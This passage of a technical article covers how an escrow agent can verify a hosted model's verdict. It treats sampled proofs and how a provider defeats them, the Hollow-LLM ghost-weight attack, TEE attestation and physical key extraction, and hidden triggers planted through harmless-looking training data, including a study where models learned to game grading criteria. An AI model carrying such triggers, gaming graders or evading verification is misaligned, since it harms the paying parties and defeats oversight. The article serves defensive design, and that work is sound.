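|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, on a smaller GPU | 315 | 3,752 s (3,878 s) | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, on a larger GPU | 153 | 450 s (570 s) | 8 MB | 10.8 s |
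| Qwen3-4B, on the larger GPU | 6 | 160 s (273 s) | 8 MB | 7.2 s |

Qwen3-0.6B is a tiny model, and 570 seconds is about 103 times as long as the model took to write the reply. The run with 315 samples followed blocks back only one step instead of three. The six samples on Qwen3-4B give two per category, so if a provider corrupted half the work in a category, the samples would miss it one time in four. Song also tested a component on a 30-billion-parameter model, but that test revealed pieces of the weights and did not tie the computation to the reply the user received.

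Recording also slows the server. In the latest version, it cut the throughput of Qwen3-4B by 1% to 13%, depending on load and text length. To limit the total overhead, Song suggests proving about 1% of replies, chosen at random, but the escrow agent would need a proof of its own reply. Hardware attestation can support a similar claim with much less overhead, for users willing to trust the chip maker.

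### Why 105 samples

Suppose a fraction σ of the blocks is bad. One random check misses them with probability 1 − σ, and *k* independent checks all miss them with probability

(1 − σ)^*k*

At σ = 0.5, 105 checks miss every bad block with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, or about one in 4 × 10³¹. The basic version needs so many checks because the provider's own hash selects the samples, so a cheating provider can change a salt and draw again until the samples avoid the bad blocks. With 20 checks, this would take about a million tries. Lim and Yong tried this attack on their own system, which checks only a handful of blocks, and according to Song it took 12.5 milliseconds.

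Song allows for *Q* = 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of the service and wants the total probability of success to stay below ε = 2⁻⁴⁰. This requires

*Q* · (1 − σ)^*k* ≤ ε, or *k* ≥ ln(*Q*/ε) / (−ln(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5, each check halves the chance of escape, so the provider needs 64 + 40 = 104 checks. Song reserves half of the permitted error for failures elsewhere in the system, which adds one more. The system draws 105 samples from each of three pools of work (reading the input, generating the reply, and choosing tokens), for a total of 315.

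A client or auditor can reduce the number of samples by choosing them with a random seed, revealed only after the provider sends its commitment. With fewer chances to retry and a weaker target of one in a million, 51 samples per pool are enough, or 153 in total. The escrow program could generate the seed inside its enclave, where neither the provider nor the host could predict it.

### One changed token

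All these numbers are based on a provider that wants to save money. Serving a cheaper model makes nearly every block bad, and compressing the weights makes a large share of them bad, so a threshold of one half is reasonable in that case. But someone who wants the escrow money can run the promised model in full and change one token.

Suppose the model writes 998 tokens of hidden reasoning, then a one-token verdict and an end marker. Someone at the provider replaces HOLD with RELEASE before the provider commits to the record. Only one of the 1,000 tokens now breaks the sampling rule. The 105 token checks have a 10% chance of including it, and 51 checks have a 5% chance. If the provider's own hash determines the samples, even the 10% chance gives no protection, because the provider sees which tokens will be checked before it publishes anything and can draw again if the replaced token is among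 them.

Song lists small tampering with output tokens among the things the system does not protect against. A provider that changed the reply *after* committing would fail verification, because the proof covers its exact text. The next table applies the same formula to smaller fractions, with the original allowance for 2⁶⁴ attempts.

| Fraction of bad tokens | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 105 |
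| 10% | 691 |
| 1% | about 7,200 |
| 0.1% | about 73,000 |

A provider could check each token of a 1,000-token reply once instead of drawing 73,000 random samples from it. For agents whose replies trigger actions, the provider must therefore check every token.

Checking only the verdict, the token that determines whether the money moves, could miss a change to the hidden reasoning. An attacker could change a word there so that it reads "the delivery meets all the criteria". The model would then probably choose RELEASE by itself, and the check on the verdict would pass. With reasoning turned off, the reply would be only two tokens long, so the samples would almost certainly catch a changed verdict. But the model would then decide what happens to about 100,000 dollars without reasoning first.

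Checking every token still leaves a gap in a system that verifies only a sample of blocks. The token check starts from the recorded result of the last layer. An attacker could alter that result for one token, in a single block, so that the altered scores make RELEASE look like a proper choice. Sampling could easily miss one bad block among so many. Closing the gap requires proving the whole computation behind the reply.

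Sable cryptographically proves the computation of its integer models. Its proof covers every generated token, the sampling and the stopping rule. FlashProve also proves the full computation of a text, but by default it checks the choice of only one token. According to Solberg, its optional check of every token in a reply uses a looser standard than requiring each to be the model's first choice. When builders compare such systems, the tokens a proof covers matter as well as the size of model it can handle.

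A provider could also get around the token check by sampling repeatedly. In FlashProve-Next, the randomness for each reply depends partly on a number the server picks, so a dishonest provider could try many numbers and keep the reply it liked. Every token would still obey the committed rule. Song places this outside the system's goals too. The first version does not let users choose sampling settings, so the escrow agent could not avoid the problem by asking for temperature zero. Sable prevents this by deriving the randomness from a number the client supplies.

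### Whose weights are they?

Even if a provider proves every step of every reply, the proof refers only to the committed weights, which the provider chose. Gong and colleagues show how a provider could exploit this with what they call the Hollow-LLM attack.

The provider has a small model but advertises a large one. It pads the small model to the advertised size with what Gong and colleagues call ghost weights, then commits to the padded model. One method adds empty layers. In a standard model, each layer adds its result to its input, so a layer with all-zero weights leaves its input unchanged. Another method makes the model wider by storing several copies of the same activations. Either way, the padded model gives the same answers as the small one. The provider serves customers with the small model and uses the padded one only to produce proofs, all of which are valid.

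In an experiment, Gong and colleagues ran a model with 6 layers of width 512 but declared it as having 12 layers of width 1,024. A genuine model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long as the small one to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text. The falsely declared model ran at the small model's speed, and proving its replies took about as long as proving the genuine large model's.

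They stress that the cryptography worked as designed, but "proof of correct inference is not proof of large-model execution". The reviewers who accepted the paper doubted that the attack would be profitable, because customers judge a model more by its answers than by its size. Customers might notice if a provider greatly exaggerated the size, and a small exaggeration would save little. That objection is fair, but the same gap allows simpler kinds of cheating. A provider could commit to last year's model, a compressed copy, or weights with a hidden trigger, and every proof would still pass.

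A test for zero weights would not solve the problem. Gong and colleagues point out that an attacker could look for other weights that pass the test without wasting effort, and that proving no such weights exist may be very hard. The test would also fail to detect an old model or a hidden trigger, since neither has to contain zeros.

### Linking the commitment to an evaluated model

For an open model, anyone can check that the provider committed to the published weights by downloading them, computing the commitment and comparing it with the provider's. Solberg designed Sable's commitment to allow this, and Gong and colleagues exclude such cases from their attack.

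For a closed model, somebody outside the provider has to establish that the committed weights have the advertised abilities. An evaluator with access to the weights could compute the commitment from the same files that it tests. An evaluator without access could test the model through the API and ask the provider to prove that a sample of the answers came from the weights in the published commitment. If another model produced 5% of 1,000 answers, proofs for 100 answers, chosen at random after all 1,000 had arrived, would expose the provider more than 99% of the time. At 570 seconds per proof, the figure for Qwen3-0.6B, the 100 proofs would take about 16 hours on one GPU, and a frontier model would need far more GPU time.

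The evaluator would then sign a statement listing the model's name, the commitment, the tests and the results. The escrow program could contain the commitment and release the money only when a RELEASE came with a valid proof against it. A ten-minute delay would hardly matter to a contractor who has spent weeks on the work. But with a commitment like Song's, which includes the hidden prompts, the program would reject every reply once the provider edited a prompt. The builder would need an agreed way to approve a new commitment, and whoever controlled that approval could also approve a worse model.

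The buyer and the contractor would still have to trust the evaluator, but only once per model version, not for every payment. They would also depend on the evaluator's choice of tests, because a model with a hidden trigger that no test set off would pass both the evaluation and the proof.

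## Running the provider's model in attested hardware

Generating a cryptographic proof of a model's reply still takes many times as much computation as generating the reply. A provider can give similar evidence with far less computation by running its model in a TEE, if the relying party is willing to trust the chip makers. The provider's server then attests its software as the escrow agent's enclave does, and the escrow program can check the attestation before it sends the contract.

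### Extending the enclave to the accelerator

A model server uses an ordinary processor to receive requests and one or more accelerators, usually GPUs, to do most of the arithmetic. A TEE on the processor alone leaves the GPU's memory open to whoever runs the machine, who could read the request there or change the weights. Some accelerators therefore have their own TEE, which isolates their memory, turns off debugging and signs evidence about the chip. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) notes that Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to offer this. The processor's TEE checks the GPU's evidence and then encrypts everything that passes between the two chips.

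Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, also describes a way to use accelerators that lack their own TEE. The server attaches the accelerator to the processor's TEE and blocks all other programs from reaching it. Data crosses between the chips unencrypted, so the paper describes this approach as not fully secure. The paper does not cover the links between accelerators. A frontier model needs many accelerators at once, so its provider would have to protect those links too.

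The weights reach the enclave encrypted. When the enclave starts, it sends a key service an attestation document containing a temporary public key. The service checks the measurement, then uses the public key to encrypt the decryption key for the weights. Only the enclave can then decrypt the weights, so a model owner can rent another company's machines without revealing the weights to that company. If customers also encrypt their requests so that only a key inside the enclave can decrypt them, neither company can read the requests.

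### Private inference does not have to prove the model

A system can meet both of these goals without showing anyone which model answered. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the enclave's program be a general loader that contains no secrets and works with many models. The program's measurement is then the same whichever weights it loads. A customer who checks the measurement learns that the software doesn't leak the request, but can't tell whether an older model wrote the answer.

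To prove which model is running, the loader has to hash the weights after decrypting them and include the hash in the signed evidence. It should do the same for the rest of the served configuration. The verifier also needs a reference value to compare with each item of evidence.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What the relying party compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's report | A genuine TEE, with debugging off, loaded this serving software | The hash of a build whose source somebody has reviewed |
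| Accelerator's report | A genuine accelerator runs in protected mode with this firmware | The chip maker's signed reference values |
| Hash of the weights | The server loaded these weights | The hash of the model that an evaluator tested |
| Hash of the configuration | These hidden prompts, filters and sampling rules apply | The hash the provider promised |
| Public key in the report | Only this enclave can read text encrypted to the key | The key the client uses for its request |
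| Signature on the answer | This enclave gave this answer to this request | The signing key in the report |

A service sold as "private" may supply only some of these rows. The escrow agent needs all of them.

### The handshake between the two enclaves

The builder first puts the reference values into the escrow program's public source code. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The model's enclave starts, checks the evidence from its GPUs, and unlocks and hashes the weights. It generates its encryption and signing keys, whose private halves never leave protected memory.
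2. The escrow program sends a new nonce.
3. The model's enclave returns its evidence, which covers the serving software, the weights, the configuration, the GPUs, the public keys and the nonce.
4. The escrow program checks the signatures against the chip makers' published roots and each value against its reference. If anything differs, it sends no request.
5. The program encrypts the request *q* to the enclave's public key. The provider's other machines can forward it but not read it.
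6. The model's enclave decrypts *q*, computes the reply *a*, and signs a hash of *q*, *a*, the nonce and the weights' hash.
7. The escrow program checks this signature before it acts on the verdict, and adds the signature and the evidence to its own attested record.

The buyer and the contractor still verify only the escrow agent. They can read in its source code that it rejects any verdict that fails step 4 or step 7.

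This exchange stops several kinds of cheating. An employee of the provider who typed RELEASE would have no key to sign it with. If the provider substituted a cheaper model, its hash would be different. The provider's front-end machines could no longer recognize the escrow agent by its fixed question, because they would see only encrypted text.

Like a dishonest host, they could still deliver the same request many times and pick out a RELEASE reply by its length. The serving software can prevent this by padding its replies and deriving the randomness for sampling from the request and its nonce. A repeated request then gets the same answer, apart from rounding effects. A reviewer should look for this rule, because a generic inference server has no reason to include it.

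There is no common format for such signed answers yet. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes one that ties together the model's identity, hashes of the input and output, and data from the attestation. It is an Internet-Draft, an early stage in setting internet standards. A receipt is evidence for a verifier to appraise, so a valid signature alone would not mean that the weights were the right ones.

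### Omega's single identity for agent and model

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* presents Omega, which runs the agent and its model on one attested platform, whereas the handshake joins two separately attested systems. Omega runs in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, on an AMD processor with an H100 GPU. Inside, a small monitor has the highest privileges, followed by the software that manages agents, and the agents and the model server have the lowest. Agents can't read one another's memory or the model's weights.

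A customer's evidence builds up in layers:

1. On first use, the customer sends a nonce and receives evidence about the virtual machine, the GPU and Omega's own software. The two sides also agree on an encryption key.
2. When an application first runs, Omega measures the agent's code, the model, any adapters and the agent's policy (a list of permitted actions), and stores the results.
3. After each run, Omega measures the input, the customer's policy and the result. It combines them with the stored measurements and a new nonce in a single report.

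The adapters matter because a small add-on can change a model's behaviour without changing the hash of the base weights. An adapter trained to favour contractors would show up in Omega's report. The researchers also used Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols, to prove that if a customer accepts a report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result with the requested application, model, data and policy. The proof assumes the hardware's own attestation works.

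The prototype lacks the design's separation into privilege levels, and the researchers also ran their performance tests without the measured start-up procedure. Omega also needs the model's weights. These are easy to get for an open model, but the owner of a closed model would have to let it run on a platform that also hosts other people's agents.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) presents a system for agent and model owners who don't trust each other. The agent and the model run in separate confidential virtual machines on one device. Each owner checks the attestation of its own virtual machine before sending it any secret code or weights, and the two machines verify each other before they exchange data. The overhead was below 5.15%, but this was measured on a prototype board because no commercial hardware yet supports the Arm technology the system needs.

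Both systems still depend on outside tools and data. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of TEEs for agents, warns that protecting one component doesn't automatically protect the rest of the pipeline. The survey found no broadly established framework that covers a production agent from end to end.

### What attested inference costs

The GPU computes at its normal speed in protected mode, but encrypting the traffic between the CPU and the GPU causes a slowdown. The slowdown matters less for large models, which do more computing per transfer. Biderman and colleagues measured this on an H100 in 2025, with models of 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

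| Test | Model size | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 16 requests processed together | 3 billion | about 28.5% |
| 4 to 16 requests processed together | 8 billion | about 4.6% |
| Queries per second, averaged over all batch sizes | 3 billion | 22% |
| Queries per second, averaged over all batch sizes | 32 billion | 0.3% |

Attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat. Overheads rose significantly when the server processed requests in batches of 32 or more. Biderman and colleagues consider such batches unusual for chat, but a busy provider may well use them to save money. All the figures come from one type of GPU, and Nvidia has since released newer ones. None of the models was close to frontier size.

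In Omega's tests, protected mode reduced the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 3% at one request per second, which is consistent with a small slowdown for the model itself. Whole agent tasks slowed down more. Each turn took 36% longer than in ordinary containers and 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines, even without counting the time spent measuring components. The paper's statement that Omega "matches the performance of non-confidential deployments" therefore overstates its performance. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, but Omega can reuse most of this work. Only the attestation of the input and output, which takes about 0.2 seconds, is repeated for each request.

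This overhead hardly matters for a single escrow decision, but a provider has to consider it across its whole service, along with the work of rebuilding its servers around TEEs.

### What the frontier companies offer

As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to give API customers a way to verify which frontier model answered. In November, Anthropic introduced its work on cryptographic proofs by acknowledging that a user today "cannot check that the responses came from the specific model" a developer names. Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs gives design principles, but *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes a research system for private inference, notes that the 2025 paper came without an implementation that others could deploy.

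OpenAI is the closest to offering this as a product. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company began a pilot with a small group of business customers on November 25. Their prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside attested hardware, so OpenAI can't read them. This would give the escrow agent the confidentiality it needs for the contractor's software, which hasn't been paid for yet. But the public descriptions concern the customer's data and don't mention a hash of the weights. The same attestation could also prove which model is running if OpenAI added that hash and published reference values.

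Google's Private AI Compute also aims to keep users' data private. According to *OpenPcc*, outsiders can hardly verify Google's promises, because the software is closed and Google provides no binary to inspect. Apple's Private Cloud Compute already supports Apple Intelligence, the company's own AI features, but it doesn't provide an API for other companies' leading models.

### Cohere's attested deployments

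Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells something closer to what the escrow agent needs. Its Model Vault Encrypted gives a customer a separate deployment in attested hardware. A proxy on the customer's side checks the evidence for both the processor and the GPU before it sends any data, as Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains. The deployment's encryption key is part of the evidence, so the host can't substitute its own key and read the traffic.

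The check depends on the processor. With AMD hardware, the proxy sends a nonce and checks the processor's evidence itself, while an Nvidia service compares the GPU's measurements with the reference values. With Intel hardware, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a signed token valid for only a few minutes. The builder has to trust fewer outside services with AMD. In the escrow case, the builder should run the proxy inside the agent's enclave, because a proxy on the host's machine would see the contract and could change the verdict.

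Every response comes with an attestation certificate that covers the policy, processor, GPU and software. Cohere's list of measured items includes the firmware, kernel, inference software and container policy, but not a separate hash of the weights. A customer who wants proof of which model is running should therefore ask how the measured software restricts which weights it loads.

Cohere's documentation describes the code as open source and reproducibly built, meaning anyone can rebuild it and get the same measurements. However, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported at the September launch that Cohere was still planning to open the full serving stack. A customer can check by trying to rebuild the exact version that its deployment attests.

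### Attested services for open models

Several smaller companies, including NEAR AI, Phala and io.net, serve open models from TEEs, so customers can compute the reference hash themselves. io.net's guide *Don't Trust, Verify* lists five checks: the GPU's report, the hash of the running container, the signing address, the signature on the response, and the nonce. Together, these show that the published container produced the response on a genuine GPU. If the container downloads its weights at startup, the checks identify the model only if the container's code also checks a hash of those weights. When a model runs on several GPUs, the client must check the evidence for each one, since a single unprotected GPU would expose part of the computation.

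A gateway can undo much of this protection. NanoGPT's *TEE Verification* warns that readable text may exist at gateway layers outside the enclave. The escrow program should encrypt its request so that only the model's enclave can read it, not the gateway.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two incidents involving such services in November. Attackers reached a Phala server that was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker exploited flaws in the serving software and ran malicious code inside the TEE. A start-up measurement would not necessarily reveal the NEAR AI attack, because the enclave had loaded the software that NEAR AI published. If the escrow agent had been using that service, the attacker might have been able to sign a false RELEASE with the enclave's own key.

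### What a closed model still needs

As with a weight commitment, an evaluator has to link the hash of a closed model's weights to a model with known abilities. A TEE lets the evaluator do this without seeing the weights. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the model's owner and an auditor load the model, the test code and the test data into a TEE. The TEE runs the benchmark and signs the result, which goes into a public registry. A user can later compare the registered model with the one a server attests. The prototype used AWS Nitro Enclaves and cost 2.2 times as much as running the same benchmarks on an ordinary processor. The registry could list the same salted commitment that the cryptographic proofs use.

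The provider also needs a public log of the versions it serves. Otherwise, it could approve a special build for one customer without anyone else knowing. Cohere's approved measurements for AMD deployments come in signed releases, and the proxy accepts a release only if its signature leads back to Rekor, a public log. A log can't prevent a bad release, but auditors can examine the record it leaves. Miller points out that they can also use such records to check what ran on a given day.

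Software updates raise the same problem as a changed weight commitment, because the escrow program needs a safe way to approve new versions. The program can wait to accept a version until it has been in the log for a set period and an agreed reviewer has approved it. The program also needs a way to reject old versions with known flaws, because those can still produce valid attestations. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, lists software updates among the unsolved difficulties of these systems.

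Finally, somebody has to read the serving code. A provider may want to keep its code secret, but the general loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend contains no secrets and could be public. Hidden prompts and safety filters could stay private, with only their hashes in the evidence. An auditor would then have to read the prompts and filters and confirm that they don't, for example, tell the model to favour one party. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper also allows letting only the model owner and the cloud company read the code. That is enough to protect those two companies from each other, but the escrow agent's buyer would have to take their word for what the code does.

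Open code doesn't guarantee a thorough review. Miller reports only one audit of this software by a professional firm, in 2025, and it covered a component that NEAR AI and Phala both use. A company that makes an app for NEAR AI had reviewed dozens of its releases since July and noticed part of the weakness, but missed the steps that made the attack possible. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, also missed a flaw in the encryption of another service, Venice.

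### Trusting the chips and the building

All of these systems assume that the hardware works as promised. The relying party has to trust the makers of the processor and the GPU to keep their signing keys safe and fix flaws, and sometimes has to trust the cloud company too. Biderman and colleagues ran their tests on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which ran closed software in the virtual machine, so their demonstration required trust in Azure even though their protocol was meant to avoid it.

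Physical attacks are a particular problem here because the provider, whose honesty is in question, may own the building that houses the servers. Researchers published three in the autumn of 2025, all requiring physical access to the server. Battering RAM and WireTap target servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Battering RAM used equipment worth less than 50 dollars, and WireTap cost less than 1,000 dollars. TEE.fail, the 15-minute attack, works on newer DDR5 servers with Intel or AMD processors. It also endangers protected GPUs, because they rely on the processor's TEE to handle their data.

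Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not meant to stop such physical attacks, and AMD said it had no plans to release a fix for TEE.fail. The research systems Omega and AgenTEE also exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, however, list physical access among the risks and cite a RAND report that recommends TEEs with physical protection when losing a model's weights would be especially dangerous.

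TEE.fail can extract the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key could use an ordinary computer to produce valid-looking attestations for any software and weights. The 1,000-dollar cost would hardly deter a dishonest insider at the provider, who would mainly need undisturbed access to a server.

A provider can strengthen its evidence by renting machines from an independent cloud company, because a physical attack would then require help from that company's staff. If the attestation identifies the individual chip, the cloud company can also publish a list of the chips in its buildings. The escrow program could then reject evidence from any other chip, including one an attacker had bought and taken apart at home.

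## Limiting the harm a dishonest provider could do

Attested hardware and a proof of every step can't protect the escrow agent from a hidden trigger phrase in the model's weights, because the weights produce the bad verdict when they are run correctly. The provider may not know about the phrase. So even a builder who has done every available check still has to limit the damage one wrong verdict can do.

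### One model behind many agents

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) design an economy in which agents with different owners write their shared rules as smart contracts on a blockchain. They list eight assumptions that the design depends on. The sixth, TA-6 ("Upstream Model Provider Honesty"), holds if nobody has trained the models behind the agents to give biased answers when an attacker's trigger appears.

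Ruan and Zhang treat a compromised provider as a different kind of attacker from a rogue agent, because many agents with separate owners may send their requests to the same weights. AgentCity checks some work by having several agents do the same task and comparing the results. If they all use the compromised model, they make the same mistake, so their results match and the mistake passes the check. The model could also mislead the system's anomaly detector and write a back door into the smart contracts.

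Escrow agents have the same weakness. Suppose 1,000 of them hold $100,000 each, in separate enclaves with separate keys. A thief who attacked the enclaves would have to break into each one, but a trigger phrase would work on all of them, putting $100 million at risk.

AgentCity limits the harm by using models from three providers, so that one compromised provider affects about a third of the evaluators. Ruan and Zhang did not test a compromised provider directly. They write that removing the risk completely would take cryptographic proof of where a model's weights came from, which no major provider offers. Such a proof would have to cover the training data too, and even a complete list of the data might not reveal a trigger.

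### How a trigger can hide in harmless data

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in small models and found that the training data could look harmless and even test as harmless. In their main experiment, they told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 "poisoned" examples with no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these examples never answered in German.

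They then trained another copy on the same 5,000 poisoned examples plus 100,000 clean ones, in which the ordinary model continued number lists for other users. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name Michael and 0% of the time otherwise. The effect depended on the clean data, since training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps did not produce it.

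Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always appear together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly credits the task. The clean examples contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. The model predicts that the student picks up a fraction *L* of the planted behaviour:

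*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*꜀))

*n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar the two kinds of task are, from 0 to 1. The constant *a* represents how strongly training resists a change linked to the task, and *c* represents how strongly it resists a change linked to the name. With *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and identical tasks, *L* rises from 3% without clean data to 76% with 100,000 clean examples. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% isn't evidence for the model.

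A second experiment planted a more harmful behavior. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its tasks' criteria under a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time with that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate was 15.7% with that prompt and 4.5% with an ordinary one. These are the highest rates each run reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the effect.

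Clarke and colleagues did not test a method for detecting triggers, but their controls show how hard detection is. An evaluator who never typed "Michael" would have seen no German. Guessing close to the trigger can help. A system prompt that resembled the one in the second experiment but did not describe the cheating produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. An evaluator of the escrow agent's model would have to guess a phrase that a contractor might hide anywhere in a software project.

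The experiments show that screening each batch of training data separately isn't enough to rule out such triggers, even when the provider is honest. The researchers used small models, poisoned the data themselves, and mostly applied a light form of retraining, so the results aren't evidence that frontier models contain these triggers.

### Rules the model can't override

The escrow program already limits the model by accepting only two words. A builder can add more rules to the same attested code, which is where Jin and colleagues put their guardrail. These rules then hold whatever the model replies.

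The program can limit payments to two fixed addresses. It can pay in stages, so that with ten milestones of 10,000 dollars, one false RELEASE costs the buyer 10,000 dollars. It can wait 48 hours between the verdict and the transfer and let either party call in an arbitrator during that time. It can also run the agreed acceptance tests in a sandbox and consult the model only if the delivery passes, so that a false RELEASE can't trigger payment for software that fails the tests.

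Someone who operates many escrow agents should also cap the total the agents pay out per day. With a cap of 500,000 dollars, a thief who knew the trigger would need 200 days to empty the 1,000 wallets. The cap should be in a contract on the blockchain, because the host can erase an enclave's memory by restarting it.

All of these rules favour the buyer. A provider that colluded with the buyer could answer HOLD forever, so the program should pass the case to the arbitrator after a second HOLD or a set number of days.

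Existing defences for agents don't always cover the model provider. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) protects agents from instructions hidden in the data they read, but treats the underlying language model as trusted. Abdollahi and colleagues consider a provider that tries to learn other parties' secrets, not one that biases the agent's decisions.

**The prompt can leave out secrets.** A provider can't leak or misuse data it never receives, so the wallet key and any passwords can stay in the enclave, which adds them to an action after the model has replied. The program can also write "buyer" and "contractor" in place of names, and leave out the price so that the provider can't pick out the valuable contracts. Placeholders would defeat a trigger tied to a name such as Michael. But the model has to read the software the contractor delivers, and the contractor could hide a trigger in a variable name. The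 program can't remove that trigger without altering the software.

**A small open model inside the enclave can make a final check**, and the program can require RELEASE from both models. Suppose the local model wrongly approves 20% of bad deliveries and rejects 10% of good ones. A provider that always answers RELEASE would then get a bad delivery approved one time in five instead of every time, but one honest contractor in ten would be sent to the arbitrator. A contractor determined to cheat could beat the 20% rate by downloading the same model and revising the delivery until it passes. The local model is probably most useful for narrow questions, such as whether the delivery includes every component the contract names.

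**Human approval above a threshold.** A builder might require human approval once payments to one contractor exceed 10,000 dollars in total. If the threshold applied to single payments, the contractor could avoid review by asking for many small ones. The reviewer should be someone neutral, not the buyer, and should look at the delivery itself, because a dishonest provider could write a convincing summary. Even so, Ruan and Zhang estimate that a reviewer with a computer science degree and ten hours of training would catch a hidden branch in a smart contract's code only 30 to 50% of the time. Their estimate is an untested guess, but it is a reason to keep the other limits in place.

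**An agent can stop when the model changes** by treating a reply from any version other than the agreed one as HOLD. This catches only changes that the provider reports, not hidden ones such as Anthropic's first safeguards in Fable 5.

The rule also needs a plan for when the provider retires the model. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but says preview models may get only about two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the first GPT-5 version, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, on December 11, six months later. A nine-month software project could therefore outlast the model meant to judge it. The parties should agree on a successor or an arbitrator when they sign, because a program that accepted the provider's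 recommended replacement would let the provider choose the judge.

### Proof-carrying contracts

Fixed rules suit an agent with two possible actions. An agent that books trips or manages accounts has far more, and its builder can't easily write a rule for each situation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that the agent prove that each action complies with the agreement before taking it. The agent runs inside an attested sandbox called the Airlock, which holds any money or documents involved and controls every tool.

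1. The parties write down, in a formal language, conditions that must hold at every moment and a goal that triggers payment. They also supply a model of each tool, which lists everything that using the tool might lead to.
2. The agent proposes an action and attaches a proof.
3. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to establish. If *C* is the set of conditions, *s* the current state and *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that the tool with input *i* might lead from *s* to *s*′, the agent has to prove that *C*(*s*′) holds for every such *s*′. Since the agent may not see everything, the proof has to work for every permitted state that would look the same to it.
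4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message.

The agent also has to prove that the tool's model allows at least one outcome. Otherwise, an action that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because any statement about all of an action's outcomes is true when there are none.

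In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed, and the Airlock rejects it. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5, which is recorded, so asking again returns the same 5. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the Airlock rejects that too. The agency gets its 300-euro fee only after the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted.

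The guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, so it also holds if a dishonest provider controls the agent's model. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the formal models of the tools. If a hotel can charge more than the formal model of the booking tool allows, the family may overspend even though every proof is valid. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theory in the proof language Lean but have not measured whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough in practice.

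Even with a perfect Airlock, the agent can choose badly among permitted actions. The agency's agent could spend the full 2,000 euros on hotels rated exactly 7 when better ones cost half as much. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match, so the agent could comply at every step and still book a trip the family couldn't use.

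Some conditions also depend on judgement. For these, the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as the truth. The hotel ratings in the travel example come from such an expert. If the expert is a hosted model, its provider decides what counts as true. "The work meets the contract" is a condition of this kind. In an Airlock, the escrow agent could easily prove that the expert had answered RELEASE, and the money would move as it does now. Proof-carrying contracts would therefore help a travel agent a lot but the escrow agent only a little, because the escrow agent's users can't write "the work meets the contract" as a formula.

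Ciliberto and colleagues note that the proofs also don't keep what the agent reads secret from its model provider. In their example, the Airlock hides the passport's contents from the agent, which can still ask the Airlock to send the document.

### Two votes out of three

If the verdict has to come from a hosted model, the escrow program can query models from three providers and pay only if at least two return RELEASE. Someone who wanted to buy a false verdict would then need help inside two companies.

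Suppose each provider wrongly approves a bad delivery with probability *p* = 1%, independently of the others. The probability that at least two do so is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.0298%

or about 0.03%. Now add a shared cause that makes all three answer RELEASE, with probability *s* = 0.5%. The joint risk becomes

*s* + (1 − *s*) · 0.0298% = 0.53%

The shared cause accounts for about 94% of the total, even though it is less likely than a failure at any single provider. It raises the expected loss on a bad delivery worth 100,000 dollars from 30 dollars to 530.

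| Rule for paying | Bad work paid, independent failures only | Bad work paid, with the shared cause | Good work held, if each provider wrongly says HOLD 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.53% | 0.03% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 0.50% | 3% |

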